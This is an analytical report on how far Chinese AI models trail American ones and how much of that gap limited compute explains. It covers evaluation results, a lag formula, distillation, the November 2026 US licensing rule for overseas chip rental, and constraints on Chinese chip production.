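The gap may be even wider in research and training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, which would be roughly 870,000 H100e, and the rest to serve users. Corvino estimates that all Chinese developers together need 128,000 H100e for training and some research. His estimate could be several times too low because it depends on what labs have disclosed about a few training runs, but even triple that would be less than half of OpenAI's research and development compute.

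Large training runs also need many chips in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that China would have to concentrate its compute more than any American lab does to make up for weaker chips, and that this is difficult while its companies compete so hard with one another.

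### What disclosure would settle the count

Figures on overseas rental would help most. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. King isn't aware of any provider that reports this to the US government. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A similar rule could require them to report how many chips Chinese companies rent, of which type and for how long. The figures would be complete only if the rule also covered providers outside the US. Since November 2026 the US has required licences for much of this rental, and those may give officials some of the figures.

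Chinese labs could also disclose the power capacity of the data centres they use, as OpenAI did. If they added a rough breakdown by chip type, Epoch AI could apply the same method to both countries. The breakdown is needed because a megawatt of Ascends provides less compute than a megawatt of Blackwells. Epoch can't yet compare the countries this way, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the five American developers, a limit it says mostly reflects how far its research has got.

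The Chinese government could make the chips inside China easier to count by breaking down its national total by chip type and defining what it means by utilisation. Several Chinese chipmakers plan to list their shares, and their prospectuses should give better sales figures. Smuggled chips will probably remain the hardest to count, because their owners have good reason to keep quiet about them. But if the government published a full breakdown, researchers could estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtracting legal imports and Chinese-made chips from the total.

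## How far Chinese models trail and how much of the gap compute explains

In 2026 most evaluations put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute should trail by about a year, or by two if its own compute doesn't grow. Chinese labs therefore trail by less than the difference in compute alone would imply, although some evaluations understate the gap.

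### What the evaluations found

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely overlap.

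The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and found a longer gap of about eight months, which put the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

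CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The July results suggest progress since April, but some of the improvement may come from leaving out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro had done badly on that test, which carried a fifth of the weight in the earlier evaluation.

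Two other estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months. Its estimate is based on the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

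| Measured by | Period or date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4–7 |
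| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |

Other organisations report the gap as a difference in scores, which usually makes it sound smaller. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap in October on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on it and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's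 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how evaluators count months. CAISI counted from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, while Epoch counts from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. On Epoch's index, the best American score stayed at about 150 from GPT-5's release until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. A Chinese model that matched GPT-5 in late April 2026 was therefore about five months behind by Epoch's method and eight by CAISI's. Small differences in score can also matter a lot, since a model scoring 148 would have been more than three months further behind than one scoring 150.

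The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's results for the same model show why it disagreed:

| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
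| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Not public | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly held back | 46% | 79% |

A developer can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the internet. Held-out tests, whose questions the evaluator keeps private, make that much harder. Some public tests are also too easy to separate the best models. V4 Pro scores only six points lower on GPQA but gets two and a half times as many questions wrong. The Stanford and LiveBench percentages may understate differences in the same way.

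CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it probably has a political agenda. The article also points out that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap in May, while CAISI showed a widening one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, so a faulty set-up is unlikely. Its results on held-out tests are probably the better guide to how Chinese models handle unfamiliar work.

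Chinese models do worst in cybersecurity. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so about 20 times (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

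All these figures also leave out most unreleased models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi thought GLM-5.2 could be considered four to seven months behind, but only if one goes by public release dates and ignores Anthropic's Mythos models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. This changes the usual range of four to eight months to six to ten.

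### How the gap changed during 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July to its smallest of the year. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but Fable 5 on only 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

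Release dates explain much of this. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June, so a Chinese model that ranked between the two in July was only about a month behind by Epoch's rule. The gap then grew by a month every month until a better Chinese model appeared. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

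SemiAnalysis describes something similar in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o after American labs had spent more than a year making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The gap then reopened on harder tests. A Chinese model that matches the current American leader may be catching up with work that American labs have already moved on from.

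The 18-point gap in November is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, five points below Opus 4.8. The same model scores 39 on a later version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, so the 12-point drop came entirely from the new tests.

American progress accounts for some of the rest. In September, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the new version. If the November scores use the same tests, the top American score rose 12 points in about two months. The gap does seem to have widened in the autumn, but the index can't show by how many months.

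### How long a lag a compute shortage should cause

The compute needed to reach a given result falls as methods improve. Suppose it falls *g*-fold every year, and that a Chinese lab has *k* times less compute than its American rival. When the American lab reaches a result, the Chinese lab has to wait until the requirement has fallen to what it can afford. The wait in years is:

lag = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

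where ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. A lab with a tenth of the compute would therefore wait about 2.1 years, roughly three times as long as the gap that CAISI measured.

But this assumes that the Chinese lab's compute stays the same while it waits, and it doesn't. DeepSeek's largest training run, for example, roughly tripled between V3 and V4-Pro. If the lab's compute grows *c*-fold a year, the formula becomes:

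lag = ln *k* ÷ ln (*c* × *g*)

If *c* and *g* are both 3, the lab can do a run nine times as demanding after a year, and it makes up a tenfold shortage in about 13 months.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar answer. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and that this alone should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. Those two numbers imply that *c* × *g* is about 13.

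The right value of *k* is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven. When OpenAI is compared with individual Chinese companies, *k* is about three for a company with a fifth of China's compute and about 85 for DeepSeek's reported fleet. The table gives the expected lag in months.

| Compute disadvantage (*k*) | *g* = 3, no growth in compute | *g* = 3, compute triples yearly | *c* × *g* = 13 |
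|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| 16 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| 85 | 49 | 24 | 21 |

The value of *g* is also uncertain. Three is a common rough figure, and Moonshot claims a similar gain, saying that K3's recipe is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's after a year's work. Some comparisons suggest much faster progress. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than nine months later, with about a twelfth of the training compute. That would make *g* almost 30, and a tenfold shortage would then put a developer only eight months behind, even if its compute didn't grow. But this is a single pair of models, Epoch calls its estimate of Sonnet's compute speculative, and developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones.

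Under most plausible assumptions, the difference in compute alone would put Chinese labs as a group 9 to 15 months behind. The observed gap, adjusted for unreleased models, is 6 to 10 months. Compute could therefore explain all of the gap, and it is unclear why the gap isn't longer.

### What keeps the gap short

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, asks whether a lab can make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. Ho considers three methods, and his main point is that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

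Ho thinks richer labs are, if anything, likely to find improvements faster. Testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions save more compute at larger scale. Richer labs also pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. A poorer lab could still invent better methods, since scarcity may push it to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute, while a lab planning an enormous run has more to lose from a failed experiment.

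A lab with less compute could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of o1's compute. However, richer labs can copy too, and a new training run may take three months even if the lab knows exactly what to do. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated most of the compute they need for research.

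The lag formula already assumes that the Chinese lab can copy every improvement in methods as soon as the leader uses it. Published research therefore helps explain why the lag isn't longer than the formula predicts, but not why it is shorter.

Ho thinks distillation helps the poorer lab most. DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 show both its power and its limits:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
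|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, equivalent in its model to a fourfold increase in compute, ChinaTalk reports. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

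In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that American models' answers give a lab a good start on reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. The evidence for and against this view is thin. The Institute for Progress based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which the lab had full access to the stronger model's reasoning, whereas Chinese labs can't see most of Claude's reasoning.

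A third possibility is that American labs use so much compute for research that their final training runs are not much larger than Chinese ones. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. If a Chinese lab has a tenth as much compute but uses 20% of it for pretraining, as labs that split their chips 3:1:1 do, the American lab has only 3.5 times as much pretraining compute. That difference would produce a lag of about seven months, close to what evaluators find.

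This probably explains less than it seems to, because post-training also requires compute, and its share rose from about 5% to 55% over the same period. Epoch estimates that the whole training run for GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later, though Epoch is unsure of the GPT-5 figure.

### Which predictions have held

If compute is the main limit, the gap should last as long as the difference in compute does, and so far it has. Every model that led Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Ho attributes the fairly steady gap to a similarly steady ratio of American to Chinese compute. In April he thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Kimi K3 seemed to contradict that forecast in July, but the results since then fit it.

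Compute is a much worse predictor of which Chinese lab will lead. Based on its reported chip fleet, DeepSeek should have been about two years behind, but CAISI put it eight months behind. The best Chinese model in November came from Moonshot, a start-up, although ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money for chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot may rent more compute than outsiders know. Even so, skill and focus count for a lot among labs that face the same export controls.

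Analysts who think Chinese labs have adapted to the compute shortage would expect the gap to hold steady or shrink. The British estimates and GLM-5.3 support this view. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu built the model by extending the post-training of GLM-5.2, without a new pretraining run. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But the case that Chinese labs have adapted relies heavily on public tests, and the autumn results make it look unlikely that open models will overtake closed ones soon.

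If access to American models matters as much as chips, the gap should be smallest on the skills that Chinese labs can copy most easily. ChinaTalk argues that this is true of coding agents, because a customer can see the code and the actions of an American model even when its reasoning is hidden. Results on public coding tests fit that argument, but results on PortBench don't, since V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. Distillation may have helped Chinese models more with familiar kinds of programming than with new ones.

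On this evidence, a shortage of compute best explains why Chinese labs haven't taken the lead. Distillation and a few very good research teams are the most likely reason they have stayed so close.

### What would settle the matter

An evaluator could run the best Chinese and American models on the same private tests every month, and American labs could disclose when each model first reached its final performance internally. These two steps would remove most of the uncertainty about release dates and training towards tests. Chinese labs could also publish the total compute behind each model, including failed runs and experiments, which would replace the guesses for *k*.

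A test of how much distillation narrows the gap has already begun. Anthropic says its new defences have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, according to the Hindustan Times. If the defences last and the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should grow towards 13 months as Chinese labs run out of new answers to train on. If Beren is right, the gap should barely change. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly separates the capabilities that Chinese labs develop at home from those that depend on the United States.

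The US restricted overseas rental only weeks after Anthropic tightened its defences, so either change could explain a wider gap. Comparing Chinese companies with one another may show which one is responsible. ByteDance wasn't among the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in September. If Alibaba and Moonshot now fall behind ByteDance on private tests, while all three lose a similar share of their compute, lost access to American models would be the more likely reason.

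## What happened when rented overseas compute was restricted in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US began to require licences for large rentals of advanced American chips to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are. The change is the closest thing so far to a test of Williams's claim, because it takes a lot of compute away from some Chinese labs and much less from others. By early December, Chinese companies were losing access to chips abroad, and people close to two labs expected delays. It was too early to see an effect in the models.

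### How the labs came to rent chips abroad

Overseas rental grew out of a gap in the October 2023 rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, required a licence to ship advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS didn't specify whether this covered a Chinese company that used chips in someone else's data centre over the network. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

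Companies in South-east Asia built data centres to meet the demand. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The law had become unclear because the Biden administration had moved the licence requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration then said it wouldn't enforce. On 31 May 2026 BIS announced that the requirement had applied all along, though it let data centres keep using chips they already had, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). After that, renting was the main apparently legal way to use the best chips.

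Moonshot depends on rented overseas compute more than most. It rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times. Semafor, citing The Information, reported in July that Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3 and was already looking for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model.

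Moonshot was still short of chips just before the new rule. In early November it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from European "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A few days later, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where US rules ban them. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server holds the usual eight chips, and a B300 is about equal to a B200, the deal was for only about 640 H100e.

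### What the rule requires

The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. BIS says the rule will stop companies from getting around existing limits "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Unusually, BIS (2026) also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

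A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, which press reports round to 750.

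The limit allows enough compute for useful research but far too little for a leading model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 758 chips. V4-Pro took about three times as much computation, which would take the same chips more than a year. Tencent's 2025 deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan was about 50 times the limit.

A lab can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company might still be able to rent several small, unconnected clusters from different providers. Moonshot has worked with many providers, but small clusters would help it more with experiments than with pretraining.

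The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Operators already providing this much compute to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027, according to VOA) or "face future export restrictions". The threat should work well on operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less well on those that already have all they need.

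According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers have to find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose the next video in an app, are exempt. A company like ByteDance could in theory move some of that work abroad and use the chips it frees at home to train models, but Chinese limits on sending user data abroad might prevent this.

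The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, so the rule isn't a complete ban. If BIS approves many applications, Chinese labs could keep much of the compute they rent now.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the US. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight say the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for some approved companies. The licence requirement makes it harder for data centres in these countries to expand, while the limit on rental affects the chips they already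 have.

### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS says some of this rental was never legal. In its view, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing capacity. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Operators that relied on the earlier advice may therefore drop Chinese customers without waiting for the February deadline.

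WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. An operator that challenged the new rule in court could cite that support as evidence that BIS had exceeded its powers. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the bill. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked for it and three other chip measures to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

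One of the three, John Moolenaar, chairs the House committee on China. He welcomed the new rule, saying it would close loopholes that China had used for years and help protect America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Feith had made the same argument to the Senate in June.

### Early signs of lost access

Three reports suggest that the rule, or the prospect of it, quickly reduced the supply of chips to Chinese companies. In the week the rule took effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the price per chip that Tencent agreed to in Japan, $150 million would have paid for about 1,900 B200s, or roughly 4,700 H100e. That is about six times the new limit and nearly a quarter of the fleet that Liang Wenfeng reportedly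 told investors DeepSeek had. The cancellation was probably linked to the rule, but this is unconfirmed because Moonshot declined to comment.

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to The Business Times. Bloomberg reported that the region now had more computing capacity than it could use, according to Tom's Hardware. The spare capacity is the strongest of these signs, because data centres lose money on idle chips and would only leave them idle if they had lost customers or were afraid to serve them. It doesn't show how much compute each Chinese lab has lost.

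### The delays that Moonshot and Zhipu expect

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, and that the capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The person thought K4, the next flagship, could slip to around the middle of 2027. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release its next major model in January 2027.

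These figures allow a rough guess at how much Moonshot relies on overseas chips. If the whole six-month interval depends on compute, doubling the interval to twelve months means that Moonshot would lose half its compute. But some of the work, such as writing code and preparing data, probably takes the same time however many chips there are. If only three of the six months depend on compute, that part would have to grow to nine months, which means Moonshot would lose two-thirds of its compute.

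Zhipu's delay began before the rule could have had much effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not released it by the 26th, when Reuters published its report. One source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

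On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a good example of a lab adapting to scarce compute. Otherwise, GLM-5.4 may just be what Zhipu could finish while its larger model was late.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and most of it is a forecast. The 12-month interval also depends on Moonshot losing all of its overseas compute, which may not happen if BIS grants some licences. But the sources gave specific dates and causes, and they said that distillation safeguards had slowed both companies. That is awkward for companies accused of distillation to admit, and a source who only wanted to blame US export controls would have had no reason to mention it.

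To get around the shortage, Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Europe is less promising than it was in early November because the limit on rental now applies there too.

### Reactions in China

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, wrote a post called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" that circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared from the internet. He told AFP that the chip rule and the American measures against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Straits Times reports, but he described the mood as worried, "not yet depressed". Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, also expected acute short-term pressure on training and data centre construction.

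Companies that build products on other companies' models had noticed little effect. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology company Inspired AI, said that very few of them train their own specialised models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips. This is consistent with the rule, since a company can keep using an existing Chinese model after the model's developer loses the chips to train the next one. These companies might feel the effects later if the labs move their domestic chips from serving customers to training.

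Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Alibaba can probably move work back to China more easily than Moonshot can, because it is larger, has its own cloud business and designs its own chips. Kyle Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, and thinks labs that have already adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start.

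### Why the evidence is hard to read

American labs tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn, so a late or disappointing Chinese model could be the result of either those defences or the compute restrictions. Chan's test is whether flagship models are delayed while smaller updates arrive on time, but it only partly helps to tell the two causes apart.

The releases so far are partly consistent with a compute shortage. GLM-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both updates, came out in the autumn, while GLM-5.5, a much larger model, is late. But safeguards against distillation reportedly also contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta to replace some of the data it lost when OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers became harder to get. If that works, the safeguards may matter less than Chen fears.

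Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow from the three to six months it cites for September to nine months. Its article attributes the growing gap to both the rental rule and tighter limits on distillation, but it presents the nine-month figure as a result of the distillation limits and gives no calculation. The figure is therefore not much use for judging the rental rule.

The rule is also only a little over two weeks old. Operators that already served Chinese companies have until February to get licences, so some large rentals have probably continued. A lab that loses access in February may already have finished pretraining its next model, and post-training takes time too. A model released in January 2027 will therefore be weak evidence of the rule's effect. The first good evidence is more likely to come between the spring and the autumn.

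### What would count for or against each view

The most useful comparison is between Moonshot, which rented a lot of compute abroad, and labs such as DeepSeek that rely more on chips in China. If Chan is right, the type of release should matter too.

| What happens in 2027 | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's K4 slips to mid-2027 or later, while DeepSeek releases flagships at its usual pace | Lack of compute is the main limit |
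| K4 arrives on time, but is smaller than K3 and further behind on private tests | Lack of compute is the main limit |
| K4 arrives by early spring, is at least as large as K3 and keeps the gap at four to eight months, although Moonshot has lost most of its overseas chips | Labs have adapted |
| Zhipu releases GLM-5.5 by March and it performs well, without new licences for overseas compute | Labs have adapted |
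| Smaller updates come late or improve little, including at labs that rented few chips abroad | Access to American models matters as much |
| Most labs slip, but ByteDance keeps up by buying other chips | Money matters as much |

Each of these results could have another explanation. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and problems with the new hardware could delay the model even if DeepSeek lost no rented compute. Moonshot could keep to its schedule because BIS gave its providers licences or because it obtained smuggled chips, rather than because it had adapted to having less compute.

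The lag formula can be used to estimate the size of the effect. In ChinaTalk's middle estimate, rented chips made up about 37% of China's compute at the end of 2025. Losing all of them would increase Chinese labs' compute disadvantage about 1.6-fold. With compute and methods together improving 9- to 13-fold a year, that would add only about two to two and a half months to the gap. A lab that lost two-thirds of its compute would fall five or six months further behind, close to the delay that Moonshot's source expects for K4.

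A small increase in the average gap would therefore not show that the rule had failed, or that compute doesn't matter. Evaluators' estimates of the gap already differ by two months or more. Moonshot's own lag should be easier to measure, if outsiders can find out how many of its overseas chips it lost.

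## Whether Chinese-made chips and licensed imports can end the shortage

New chips should ease China's shortage in 2027 but are unlikely to end it before 2028. In 2026 China probably gained about 600,000 H100e within its borders, while OpenAI alone was on course to gain about 5 million. Huawei can't make enough Ascends, mainly because it lacks memory for them, and the Chinese government has kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington agreed to license.

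### What limits Chinese chip production

A chip factory prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, or wafer, by projecting patterns of light. The finest circuits normally require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML and which China can't buy. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines that use light with a longer wavelength. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC breaks each complex pattern into several simpler ones and prints them in turn. The method works, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way, but each extra printing step takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before. Chinese contacts told Graylin that China is about five years from having a usable EUV machine of its own.

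These extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC for 7-nanometre chips. A wafer can hold about 60 processors the size of an H100's. SMIC would get 24 working processors from each wafer at a 40% yield, compared with 54 for TSMC at 90%.

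Low yields make Ascends expensive but probably aren't the main limit on output. SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That implies a starting point of about 20,000 wafers a month, enough for nearly 6 million large processors a year at a 40% yield. Even if phone chips took half the wafers and each Ascend needed two processors, SMIC could supply about 1.4 million Ascends a year, almost twice Huawei's target for 2026.

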